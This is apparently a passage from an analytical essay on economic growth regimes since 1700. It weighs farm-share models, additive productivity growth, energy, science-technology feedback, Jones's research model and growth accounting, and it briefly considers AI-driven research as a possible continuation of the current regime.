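*On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2023), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, comes closest to a formal statement of grouping. It models an economy with two ways of producing the same good. One needs land, so each extra worker adds less output than the last, while the other needs only labour and doesn't have these diminishing returns. At first everyone works the land. Once the other technology is productive enough, workers start switching to it, and the share still working the land falls by the same percentage every year.

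Because the rate of decline is constant, a few recent figures are enough to project the share back to the date when it was 100%. Call the farm share h and its yearly rate of decline d. The starting date is then

t* = t + ln(h)/d

In 1954, for example, 9% of American workers were in agriculture, and in the model that share falls by about 3.1% a year. Since ln(0.09) is −2.41, falling from 100% to 9% takes about 77 years, which puts the start of the decline in the late 1870s. Using all the figures since 1949, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke get 1875 for the United States and 1812 for Britain. The American date is close to 1870, De Long's date for the start of modern growth.

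The model also predicts that growth in income per head starts at the slow rate of the farming economy and rises toward the rate of the newer technology. The gap between current and final growth shrinks at the same pace as the farm share. For the United States, the farm data imply that each year's gap is 96.9% of the previous year's. When Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke fitted the same kind of curve to American income per head from 1875 to 2016, they got 97.7%. Recent farm employment thus gives a fair description of 140 years of income growth, with no break for electricity or computers.

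They describe the British match as almost equal too, with 97.9% implied and 99.7% fitted, but these figures correspond to very different speeds. At 97.9%, half the gap closes in 33 years, so Britain would have completed most of its acceleration by 1900. At 99.7%, half the gap takes 231 years to close, and Britain would still be less than halfway through its acceleration. The American figures match reasonably well, at 22 and 30 years.

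The estimated starting dates are staggered, as the two-group example requires: 1851 for Sweden, 1874 for Japan, 1930 for Brazil, 1965 for India and 1977 for China. Some of the other dates are hard to believe. The estimate for Germany is 1908, when it was already a major industrial power, and Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke concede that 1889 may be decades too late for France.

The British date has a similar problem. In the model, workers start leaving farming only at the onset of the transition, but Bouscasse and colleagues cite estimates by Patrick Wallis and two co-authors in which the share of English workers in farming begins a long fall around 1600. The model's dates are best read as projections from recent trends, not as records of when industrialization began.

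The model's fit to American growth since 1875 is useful but limited evidence for a single regime. The model assumes that productivity outside farming grows at a constant rate after the transition begins, and Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke did not test it against a version in which a new technology raises that rate around 1900. Such a version, with two regimes, might also fit the data.

### Productivity growth in constant steps

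Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) makes the clearest case for several breaks. In it, as in later work by Jones and colleagues, productivity rises by a constant amount each year, but major technologies can change that amount. Philippon used Britain as the leading economy up to 1914 and the United States from 1890. The amounts below are scaled so that each country's productivity in 1890 is 1.

| Years | Country | Yearly rise in productivity | Rise as a share of the starting level |
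|---|---|---|---|
| About 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.82% |
| 1890–1933 | United States | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 0.057 | 3.3% |

The first British break falls somewhere between 1650 and 1700 and the next around 1830. The best estimate for the American break is 1933, but Philippon stresses that it could have come at any time from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War. He attributes the American break to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine. Jones and colleagues confirm a break in the 1930s with a different statistical method, and find little evidence of another since.

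The American break is the hardest to group with the others. By the 1930s the United States was the leading economy, so industry spreading from elsewhere cannot account for it. Earlier annual productivity gains are also much too small to explain later growth. If British productivity had kept rising by 0.0014 a year since 1650, it would have reached only about 0.92 by 2019, below its actual level in 1890. On the view that the breaks are separate, growth needs a new one every century or so, and Philippon puts the chance of another at 0.5% to 1% a year.

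The breaks look different in percentage terms because the growth rate jumps at each one and then declines. American productivity rose from 1 in 1890 to about 1.75 in 1933 and about 8 in 2019. Growth therefore averaged 1.3% a year before the 1933 break and 1.8% after it, a modest increase rather than a many-fold one. When Jones and colleagues fitted a model with constant percentage growth and two breaks, growth stepped up around the 1940s and back down around the 1960s.

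In the single-regime argument, regimes differ in their growth rates, so transitions should be counted using the percentage measure. By that measure, the 1930s were not a transition. But Philippon's result is still evidence against the claim that all growth since 1700 has the same source. A steady growth rate could come from a succession of new technologies, each replacing the fading effect of the last.

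This evidence is stronger for the 20th century than for earlier periods. The American data after 1930 are good and strongly favour constant steps. For Britain, Philippon had no figures on hours worked, so he estimated productivity from income per head, using assumptions he calls "heroic". People probably worked longer hours from the late 17th century on, which would make productivity appear to rise. British growth before 1914 was also slow enough that constant steps and constant percentages predict it about equally well. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, likewise describes the tests as resting mostly on 20th-century data.

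Around 1900, productivity was rising by 0.0058 a year in Britain and by 0.017 in the United States, with each country's 1890 level set to 1. A frontier series that switches from Britain to the United States at that point therefore shows the yearly rise tripling without any new technology. This increase is separate from the breaks within each country.

*Additive Growth* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also raises the concern that the model fits total factor productivity better than it fits output growth. Philippon's explanation is that rising productivity attracts investment, so output per hour curves upward even when productivity rises in a straight line.

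### Population, catch-up and the frontier

The table roughly splits world growth into population growth, growth in income per head in the leading economy, and the speed at which average world income gains on that economy or falls behind. This shows how much the leading economies contributed to the 20th-century acceleration. The figures are Maddison's, and the leading economy is Britain before 1870 and the United States after 1913.

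| Growth, % a year | 1700–1870 | 1820–1870 | 1913–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross world product | 0.65 | 0.93 | 3.02 |
| Population | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.41 |
| Income per head in the leading economy | 0.55 | 1.26 | 1.91 |
| World average relative to the leading economy | −0.34 | −0.73 | −0.30 |

World growth was about 2.1 percentage points higher in 1913–2001 than in 1820–1870. Faster population growth added 1.0 point, nearly half of the increase, and faster growth in the leading economy added 0.65 points. The remaining 0.4 points came from the spread of growth to other countries, which on average still fell behind the leader, but more slowly than before.

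Income per head depends on capital, education and hours as well as productivity, so 0.65 points is a generous estimate of what new technology at the frontier contributed. The estimate also depends on which country is treated as the leader. Between 1870 and 1913, income per head grew by 1.8% a year in the United States, where the rate has been very steady since, but by only about 1% in Britain. Frontier growth therefore nearly doubles just after 1913 if Britain is the leader until then, but hardly changes if the United States already is.

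Population growth has since slowed, so part of the acceleration has reversed. The earlier rise came partly from better sanitation and medicine, which lowered death rates, and was not simply a by-product of factories. Much of that medical and sanitary knowledge dates from the late 19th century or later. If it counts as a separate source of growth, the case for a new regime after 1900 is stronger than the productivity figures alone suggest, although that regime would have brought more people, not faster-rising incomes.

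Catch-up growth is the extra growth a country can achieve by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere. It was strongest after the Second World War. With American productivity in 1947 set to 1, Philippon finds that productivity rose by 0.037 a year in the euro area from 1947 to 1990, 0.029 in Japan and 0.023 in the United States. From 1991 to 2019, the annual rise fell to 0.016 in the euro area and 0.012 in Japan, but increased to 0.027 in the United States.

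These figures help explain why the world economy grew by almost 5% a year for two decades and then slowed. In Maddison's data, 1950–1973 is the only period since 1820 in which average world income gained on that of the United States. As Europe and Japan neared the frontier, they had less left to copy, although Philippon thinks their slowdown since the 1990s is larger than the end of catch-up would explain.

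Other countries then took over part of this role. According to Jones and colleagues, Chinese productivity stagnated until about 1980 and then rose strongly. This fits the 1977 starting date from the farm-employment model. World income per head grew by about 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2025, faster than its average for 1913–2001. Yet US productivity growth had fallen below 1% a year by the end of Philippon's series. Fast world growth in this century is therefore weak evidence of a new source of growth at the frontier.

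The country evidence supports grouping growth after 1900 with that of the 19th century, but gives much less support to a regime that begins at full strength in 1700. Compared with 1700–1870 as a whole, world growth rose by 2.4 percentage points. Faster growth in the leading economy accounts for about 1.4 of those points, and the spread of growth for almost nothing. This is because Britain sped up partway through the period. Its income per head grew by roughly 0.3% a year from 1700 to 1820 and by 1.3% a year from 1820 to 1870.

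This British acceleration of the early 19th century is proportionally larger than any later change in the leading economy's growth. Philippon's estimates have a break at about the same time. Those of Bouscasse and colleagues do too, but Bouscasse and colleagues chose the date in advance.

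## Which innovations growth still depends on

The argument for a single regime starts from the claim that growth still depends on innovations from around 1700. Those innovations could be particular machines still in use, an energy supply that no longer depends on farmland, or a method of producing inventions. Whether there has been one regime or several depends on which of these is meant.

### From the steam engine to the power station

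Steam power is the best example for the machine reading. In 1712 the English ironmonger Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot and the engine burned far less coal. Around 1800 engineers began to push the piston with high-pressure steam. Piston engines kept getting larger for another century, up to the huge ones in the power station that ran the New York subway in 1904. The essay *Steam Revolution* (2024) recounts how the steam turbine was already overtaking them while that station was being built.

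Only part of a modern steam power station descends from the 18th-century steam engine. Like Watt's engine, the station boils water, gets work out of the expanding steam and condenses it in a separate vessel. But the steam expands through the rows of blades in a turbine and spins a shaft directly, without a piston. *Steam Revolution* traces the turbine to water power, steam's oldest rival, where engineers had been developing similar machines for decades. The shaft turns a generator, which relies on Michael Faraday's discovery in 1831 that a moving magnet produces a current in a wire.

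No agency seems to publish the steam turbine's share of world electricity, but it can be roughly estimated from the fuels used. Nearly all coal plants and all nuclear plants use steam turbines, according to *Electricity in the United States*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration. Coal supplied 33.1% of the world's electricity in 2025 and nuclear power 8.9%, according to Pew Research Center's *How global energy production is changing in 6 charts* (2026). That puts the steam turbine's share at about 42% or more.

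Gas supplied another 21.7%. Many gas plants burn the fuel in a gas turbine and use the waste heat to run a steam turbine. Visualizing Energy's *Power plant efficiency since 1900* attributes the rising efficiency of gas plants to this arrangement. If steam turbines produce about a third of gas-fired power and nearly all power from wood and other plant matter, they generate roughly half of the world's electricity.

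Steam turbines' share of the world's electricity is falling. Coal and nuclear power together supplied 55% of the total in 2000. Solar panels, which have no boiler and no moving parts, went from 0.01% to 8.8% over the next 25 years. Steam turbines produce more electricity than in 2000 only because total generation has grown so much.

Many other important inputs have a weaker link to the 18th century, or none.

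| Present-day input | First practical version | 18th-century ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-spun cloth | 1760s | Dates from the period itself |
| Precision machine tools | 1770s | Date from the period itself |
| Petrol cars | 1880s | The piston and cylinder of the steam engine |
| Public electricity supply | 1880s | None |
| Cheap aluminium | 1880s | None |
| Fertilizer made from nitrogen in the air | 1910s | None |
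| Antibiotics | 1940s | None |
| Transistors | 1940s | None |

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil has made the fullest case for a later date. The publisher's summary of his *Creating the Twentieth Century* calls 1867–1914 the greatest watershed since settled farming. The telephone, photographic film and the first light bulbs date from the start of this period. Power stations, electric motors, steam turbines and cars followed at its peak in the 1880s. Smil's shorter piece, *The Miraculous 1880s*, follows an office worker through an ordinary morning. She takes an electric lift (1889), buys a Coca-Cola (1886) from a vending machine (1883) and writes with a ballpoint pen (1888).

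The 1880s needed the iron, coal and workshops of the 1780s, but that is not enough to support the machine reading, because the 1780s needed farming in the same way. If depending on an earlier invention were enough to put a later one in the same regime, no regime could ever end, and the industrial age would still belong to the farming regime.

Smil's dating undermines only part of the single-regime argument. If the great break since farming came in 1867–1914, the first step would fail, because growth would rest on inventions made long after 1700. But the third step's count of two great transitions would still be correct, with the 18th century as a prelude to the second.

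### Energy that needs no farmland

The best-known version of the energy reading comes from the historian E. A. Wrigley. He called pre-industrial economies organic because they got almost everything they used, including most of their energy, from plants. Plants need land, so a society that wanted more firewood had to accept less grain or wool. Coal removed that trade-off because it formed from plants that grew hundreds of millions of years ago, and a mine takes up very little land.

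Wrigley compared coal output with the woodland needed to replace it, and a rough version of his calculation can be done for 1850. Coal supplied 1,689 petajoules in England and Wales that year. If a hectare of managed woodland yields five tonnes of dry wood a year, at 18 gigajoules a tonne, it provides 90 gigajoules a year. Replacing the coal would then have taken nearly 19 million hectares of woodland, but England and Wales cover about 15 million.

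By this standard, the regime is still in place. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Fossil fuels made up 86.2% of it, a record low (Evans and Nam, 2026, *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*).

They also explain why this figure overstates the role of fossil fuels. It includes all the energy in coal, oil and gas, about two-thirds of which escapes as waste heat, but only the electricity from wind and solar power. If a third of fossil energy does useful work and the other sources lose nothing, fossil fuels provide 28.7 units of useful energy for every 13.8 from everything else, or about two-thirds of the total. The true share is somewhat higher, because nuclear plants also waste most of their heat.

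Renewables account for a growing share of the increase in energy supply. *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), a summary by Ember, a think tank that co-wrote the review, reports that renewables added more energy in 2025 than oil, gas or coal individually, for the first time outside a recession. The three fossil fuels together still supplied about 6 of the 10 exajoules of growth. Over the decade to 2025, renewables met about 30% of the increase in energy supply, compared with less than 5% two decades earlier.

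Under a strict version of the energy reading, the regime would end if solar power replaced fossil fuels, even if the world economy kept growing at 3% a year. It makes more sense to define the innovation as energy that does not compete with crops for land. Solar panels meet that definition well enough, since they turn about a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, while crops store less than a hundredth.

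The economic historian Joel Mokyr rejects the energy reading. In *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation* (2008), he points out that western Europe already relied heavily on coal and peat for home heating and many industrial processes before the Industrial Revolution. He thinks the important change was in what people knew about nature and how they organized that knowledge. The timing in England supports him, because coal already supplied half of the country's energy in 1700, when growth was still very slow.

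But even if Mokyr's objection is right, growth may have needed coal to continue. Knowledge may have started growth, and cheap energy may then have kept a shortage of land from stopping it. Land became less important to English production after 1760, which is consistent with this explanation.

Energy also explains only part of later growth. The Energy Institute notes that world energy use has risen sixfold in 75 years and the world economy 14-fold, so output per unit of energy has more than doubled. The role of energy gives fairly good support for treating growth since 1700 as one regime, because the move away from land-based energy removed a limit on growth, and the faster growth after 1900 still depended on that limit being gone. It explains much less about why productivity keeps rising after the limit is removed.

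### Science applied to production

Simon Kuznets, who helped create modern national income statistics, offered an explanation of that rise in his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth* (1971). He defined an epochal innovation as a major advance in knowledge that becomes the dominant source of growth over a long period and spreads to a substantial part of the world. He treated growth since the late 18th century as one epoch and argued that its epochal innovation was the use of modern science as the basis of technology. He placed major inventions from Watt's steam engine through electric power to plastics and atomic energy within this epoch, so by his definition an epoch can continue after all its original machines have been replaced.

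Kuznets thought growth must have a new source, partly because output per person, population and productivity had all grown so much faster than before and people had moved out of farming so quickly. This shows at most that something changed, and leaves open whether the same source has been at work ever since.

His account of how growth sustains itself is more useful. Large-scale use of a new technology earns an economy a surplus that can pay for research. It also gives scientists better instruments and new data on how materials behave under industrial conditions. The resulting discoveries lead to further technology.

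Kuznets called dividing history into epochs "a complicated intellectual choice" and asked whether the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s came from new scientific potential or from countries catching up. For Europe and Japan, productivity figures since then suggest that catching up was a large part of it. Kuznets also wondered whether space exploration might be the start of a new epoch.

### How science and technology feed each other

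Mokyr explains the mechanism in more detail, separating knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make things. In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr (2005) argues that before 1750 people made iron without metallurgy and practised medicine without microbiology. Medieval Europe invented the mechanical clock, movable type and spectacles, but these added little to total output, and most growth came from trade and better institutions.

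People could not easily improve a technique if they did not know why it worked. They had to try "every bottle on the shelf", as Mokyr puts it. Some understanding of the process narrows the search and helps people adapt a technique to new uses. Bleaching cloth, for example, was a bottleneck for the 18th-century textile industry until chemists discovered chlorine and found that it could bleach.

Influence also runs the other way, from technology to science. Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, his own Nobel lecture, gives several cases:

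- Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke's vacuum pump followed, and then the early steam engines, which depended on creating a vacuum.
- In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister built a microscope lens that removed the blurring and false colours of earlier ones. Biologists could then see bacteria clearly, which made the germ theory of disease possible.
- X-ray crystallography, developed in the 1910s, helped to reveal the structure of DNA in 1953.

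A pair of equations, which are not Mokyr's own, can illustrate why growth lasts only if influence runs both ways. Let S be scientific knowledge and T technology:

dS/dt = a·T

dT/dt = b·S

The parameter *a* measures how much technology helps science, and *b* measures how much science helps technology. If *a* is zero, science does not advance and technology improves by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. If *a* and *b* are both positive, science and technology eventually grow at the same constant rate, √(*ab*).

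In *Global Economic History*, Robert Allen attributes the Industrial Revolution more to economic incentives than to science. He argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that replaced workers with fuel. The machines raised productivity, which in time raised wages, and higher wages made it worthwhile to invent more labour-saving machines. Allen thinks the 18th-century inventions were distinctive because they started a continuing stream of others. He and Mokyr disagree about why the stream began, but both think it continues.

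The 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, half of which went to Mokyr, gave this view official recognition. The scientific background to the award describes the Industrial Revolution as the transition between two regimes. It credits Mokyr with identifying conditions for sustained growth that first came together at that time and have been present ever since, which comes close to grouping growth since the Industrial Revolution into one regime.

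The method reading also fits a date near 1700 better than the other two readings do. Mokyr argues that intellectual changes in the century before the Industrial Revolution created the technological part of modern growth. If the new ideas took time to affect output, that would explain why the world figures show so little change around 1700.

### Weak points of the method reading

It is unclear how much science contributed at the start. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, acknowledges that its influence was very uneven and that many scholars dismiss it for the whole period before the 20th century. He quotes a historian who says the textile machines used no principle that would have puzzled Archimedes. The railway pioneer George Stephenson and the ironmaker Henry Cort had little or no formal training. Water power better supports Mokyr's case for science, since it had improved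 only slowly for almost two thousand years before engineers began to use mathematics and systematic experiments in the 18th century.

A supporter can avoid this problem by defining the method as systematic experiment and shared knowledge, whether or not anyone called it science, but this definition makes the claim even broader.

Another difficulty is productivity, which should have risen noticeably in the 18th century if a new method of invention was driving growth. Broadberry (2016), in *The Characteristics of Modern Economic Growth Revisited*, points out that Kuznets had data from before 1850 for only three countries. Using newer estimates, Broadberry attributes just a third of the acceleration in British output between the early 18th and mid-19th centuries to faster productivity growth, most of it after 1830. He attributes the other two-thirds to more workers and more capital.

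Broadberry proposes a different change, which is that economies stopped shrinking. Italy and Spain had long periods of growth before 1800 but then lost most of the gains. Dutch productivity grew by 0.64% a year from 1540 to 1620, faster than Britain's did at any time in the 18th or 19th century, and then fell sharply. But Britain's income per person rose after 1650 and kept rising.

This means that the method had only a small measurable effect for more than a century after 1700. The evidence that it was the source of growth becomes strong only in the 19th century, which is also when the case for a second break begins. The small early effect does not refute Mokyr, because knowledge is harder to lose than trade routes, so growth based on knowledge should suffer fewer reversals. Mokyr makes a similar point about the fragility of growth based on trade.

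### Laboratories, corporations and world markets

Brad De Long places that break around 1870. In *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), he argues that three institutions came together at about that time. Industrial research laboratories made invention a routine activity that companies could hire staff to do, large corporations developed the results and put them to use, and cheap transport and communication gave them a world market.

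According to De Long's *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, about four-fifths of the world economy has become roughly 25% more productive every thirty years since 1870, or 0.8% a year. The other fifth, a partly different set of industries each time, has become five times as productive every thirty years, or 5.4% a year. Weighted by their shares, these gains double average productivity in thirty years (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2).

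De Long describes a slower version in the century before 1870, in the lands around the English Channel and their North American offshoots, where the leading industries took 100 years to raise their productivity fivefold. The table is based on the assumption that the rest of the economy grew proportionally more slowly too. De Long also says that productivity in the Channel region roughly doubled in the three centuries before 1770.

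| Period | Years for average productivity to double | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1470–1770 | 300 | 0.2 |
| 1770–1870 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Since 1870 | 30 | 2.3 |

By these figures, growth roughly tripled around 1770 and again around 1870. Anyone who calls the first change a transition on this evidence needs a separate reason not to count the second.

The figures are rough, however, and the comparison overstates later growth relative to earlier growth. The first two rows cover the leading region, while the last covers the whole world, including countries that were catching up. The last rate is also higher than in Maddison's data, where world income per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1913 and 2001. With that rate, the second change is a little more than a doubling.

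De Long also writes that "the same process" was under way before 1870, only more slowly. That fits a change of pace better than a new source of growth. In the two equations, a research laboratory raises b, because it employs people to turn scientific findings into products, and better instruments raise a. Both changes raise the growth rate, but science and technology affect each other in the same way as before.

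There is still a good argument that the laboratories were something new. An 18th-century economy could not easily buy more invention, because invention depended on curious gentlemen and gifted craftsmen who mostly funded themselves. Once companies and governments hire researchers, growth depends on how many they hire and how productive those researchers are. If regimes differ in what limits growth, this change is a stronger reason to place a break around 1870 than any list of inventions.

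### Five revolutions since 1771

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies how technologies spread, divides the same period more finely. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she identifies five technological revolutions and dates each from an event that showed what the new technology could do:

- 1771: water-powered cotton mills and canals
- 1829: steam engines and railways
- 1875: steel, electricity and heavy engineering
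- 1908: oil, cars and mass production
- 1971: microprocessors and telecommunications

In her account, each revolution starts with a burst of speculative investment in the new technology. A financial crash usually follows, and then a longer period in which the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

These revolutions began 50 years apart on average, but most of them did not make growth many times faster, as a new growth regime requires. Growth in British income per person roughly quadrupled around the time of the second revolution. In the United States, growth in income per person has stayed close to 2% a year through the last two. If every revolution had marked a new regime, transitions would be common and another would be due about now.

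Perez's scheme therefore suggests that a regime can replace its main technologies several times without much change in its growth rate. This counts against the machine reading, since the cotton mills of 1771 are no longer central to the economy, but is compatible with the method reading, in which each set of inventions is expected to give way to the next.

### Would research by AI be a continuation?

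Of the three readings, the method reading best supports treating all growth since about 1700 as one regime, but it does so by being very general. It covers lone craftsmen, university scientists and corporate laboratories, and it could easily cover AI systems that do research.

Mokyr treats AI as another technology that helps science, as Lister's microscope did. He calls it a fabulous research assistant and discusses it directly after high-powered computers, lasers and gene editing, in a series of research tools that began with the telescope. One of his examples is a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures.

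Suppose that AI then raised world growth from 3% to 30% a year. The product of a and b would have to rise a hundredfold, but the two equations would stay the same. Mokyr allows for something like this in saying that the feedback between science and technology may diverge, meaning that growth need not settle at a steady rate. If explosive growth can happen inside the present regime, the rarity of new regimes is no evidence against it. The method reading would therefore support the second step of the single-regime argument, grouping, but make the fourth step irrelevant to the question people care about, which is how likely explosive growth is.

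A defender of the single-regime view could define the source of modern growth more narrowly, as human beings doing research with tools. AI that replaced the researchers would then be a new source, and the rarity of past transitions would count against it. But if a change in who does the research can start a new regime, the defender has to explain why one did not start around 1870, when research moved from self-financed amateurs and craftsmen to salaried laboratory staff.

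## Why growth stayed steady through electricity and computers

Growth in the United States did not accelerate when companies began hiring researchers in the late 19th century. Income per person there has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). That is enough to raise income nearly twentyfold. Over that period, Americans began using electric motors, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and computers, yet the long-run growth rate barely changed.

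This steadiness supports the single-regime argument, because it suggests that even very large inventions do not start a new regime. But it needs an explanation, since growth had been speeding up before it became steady.

### How people and ideas fed each other

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer explained the earlier acceleration as a feedback loop between population and technology. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, so a larger population produces more inventions. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it. In a poor farming economy, better technology mostly feeds more people instead of making anyone richer, and the larger population then invents still more.

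Suppose technology improves at the rate c·p, where p is the population and c is what each person adds. As in England before industry, extra people lower income because land is limited. If land's share of output is a third, a 1% improvement in technology can support 3% more people at the same income. Population growth is then three times technology growth:

growth rate of p = 3c·p

A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, which gives a hyperbolic curve. In Kremer's main fit to population estimates going back a million years, each billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to yearly population growth.

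| Year | Population (billions) | Growth implied by the fit (% a year) | Actual growth from that year to the next estimate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The rule closely matches the figures for 1700 and 1900, partly because it was fitted to them. But it clearly fails later, since with today's eight billion people it implies population growth of more than 4% a year, and the actual rate is below 1%.

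Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and therefore more people to begin with, made faster technological progress. This evidence does not depend on the shape of the world curve, so the doubts about ancient population figures only partly apply to it.

China and India don't fit the theory well, since both had enormous populations and neither led the world in modern invention. Kremer allows for this by assuming that poorer people invent less. Extra people lower income, which makes each person less inventive. Total invention still rises with population unless a person's chance of inventing something increases faster than the cube of income.

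### How falling birth rates broke the loop

For the loop to keep income constant, population has to grow three times as fast as technology. That becomes impossible once technology improves fast enough, because people can have only so many children. If population can grow by at most 2% a year, it can absorb technological progress of only about 0.7% a year, and any progress beyond that raises incomes.

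Higher incomes then lower birth rates. Kremer cites several reasons: parents' time becomes more valuable as wages rise, women in particular give up more pay by staying at home, and families spend more on educating each child. This fits the fall in world population growth since the late 1960s.

After this change, more researchers still produce more ideas, and more ideas still raise output. But extra output no longer produces extra people, so it no longer automatically adds researchers.

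### Jones's model of growth

Jones's model describes growth after that break. Let A be the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, and R the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of A is

growth of A = R^λ / A^β

The number λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, each further 1% rise in productivity takes more research than the last.

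For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

In the simplest version, income per person is proportional to A, so it grows at this rate too. Jones calls the multiplier γ. Researchers' share of the population can rise for a long time, but not above 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Income per person then grows at γ times the population growth rate.

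If λ = 1 and β = 3, then γ is one third, and technology improves by 1% a year when the number of researchers rises by 3% a year. If that number suddenly doubles and then goes on rising by 3% a year, technology growth jumps to 2%. But the extra researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years. In the end, technology is 26% better than it would have been (2^(1/3) = 1.26) and is again improving by 1% a year.

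Jones's explanation for the steady growth is that an invention that doubles every researcher's productivity has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Electricity or the computer can make people much richer and speed up growth for a few decades, but neither permanently changes the growth rate, because the number of researchers keeps growing at the same rate as before.

This model also suggests why the rise of research laboratories did not start a new regime. Laboratories let the number of researchers grow faster than the population, but in the model that growth was needed just to keep technology improving at a steady pace.

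### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

The model depends on β being above zero. Jones and three co-authors tested this by comparing research effort with results, in work they published as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. This growth of 35% a year held for decades after 1971, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had grown by nearly 7% a year to keep chip density growing at that steady rate. Dividing 7% by 35% gives a β of about 0.2.

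Chips are the usual example of ideas getting harder to find, but the problem looks much worse in the American economy as a whole. The number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling. If research effort grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1.3%, β is about 3. For maize and soybean yields, Bloom and his co-authors got even higher values, of 6 or 7.

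Some growth theorists had proposed models that keep β at zero. In these models, the number of products grows with the economy, so the number of researchers per product stays the same, and steady research on each product gives steady progress. The chip figures count against this explanation because research effort rose 18-fold within a single product line.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series raises a different objection. It sees no reason to treat constant percentage growth as the natural standard, because productivity could instead rise by constant amounts, as Philippon argues. This is a good point about chips, where a β of 0.2 means that each researcher adds more transistors than before. But it doesn't hold for the economy as a whole, where β is 3 and a constant number of researchers achieves smaller gains over time even in absolute terms.

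But the figure of 3 is rough. Jones suspects that official counts miss much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of business. If they missed a larger share of it in the 1930s than they do now, research has grown less than the counts show, and the true β is lower.

### Where the 2% came from

With γ at one third and population growing by 1% a year, income per person should grow by about 0.3% a year in the long run. In the United States, it grew by 2% a year. Jones explains the difference with a rough breakdown of American growth since 1950.

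| Source of growth | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| A growing population, and so more researchers | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Of the sources of growth, only population growth can continue indefinitely. Over the 20th century, the average American's schooling rose from 4 years to 13. If each year of school raises output by 5% or a little more, this added half a percentage point to growth each year. But schooling cannot rise forever, and neither can the share of people in work or the share doing research.

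The steady 2% therefore looks partly like luck, because temporary boosts contributed more than four-fifths of it and happened to arrive at a fairly even pace. On this account, the United States has been in transition to a much lower growth rate throughout its modern history.

The breakdown depends on γ, which Jones assumes rather than measures directly. Kremer used a version of the same model and took 2% annual technology growth and 1% population growth as the long-run state, which implies a γ of 2. With that value, population growth alone would be enough to keep technology improving at its present pace. Jones cites studies of migration that suggest values between 0.7 and 1.3.

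Rising research effort is the main evidence against the higher values of γ. If research has grown by 4% a year, a γ of 2 implies that technology should have improved by 8% a year, and a γ of 1 implies 4%. The recorded rate is far below both. A γ well below 1 therefore seems more likely, unless the counts of researchers are badly wrong.

### What steam, electricity and computing added

Jones's model treats all ideas alike. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts instead estimated how much individual general-purpose technologies contributed to growth. These are technologies that most of the economy uses and that prompt further inventions.

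Crafts uses growth accounting, which divides growth in output among its sources. A technology contributes when workers get more equipment that uses it. Crafts measures this contribution by multiplying the growth in equipment per worker by the share of national income that the equipment earns. A technology also contributes when it becomes cheaper to produce or run.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) calculates that steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to British growth between 1850 and 1870, its highest contribution in any period he examined. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, but income from steam engines was only 1.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 points of growth a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06, and railways added 0.26.

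The table shows later estimates for all three technologies from *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021). Computing here includes software and telecommunications equipment.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth in labour productivity (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity (United States) | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
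| | 1919–1929 | 0.37 |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| Computing (United States) | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

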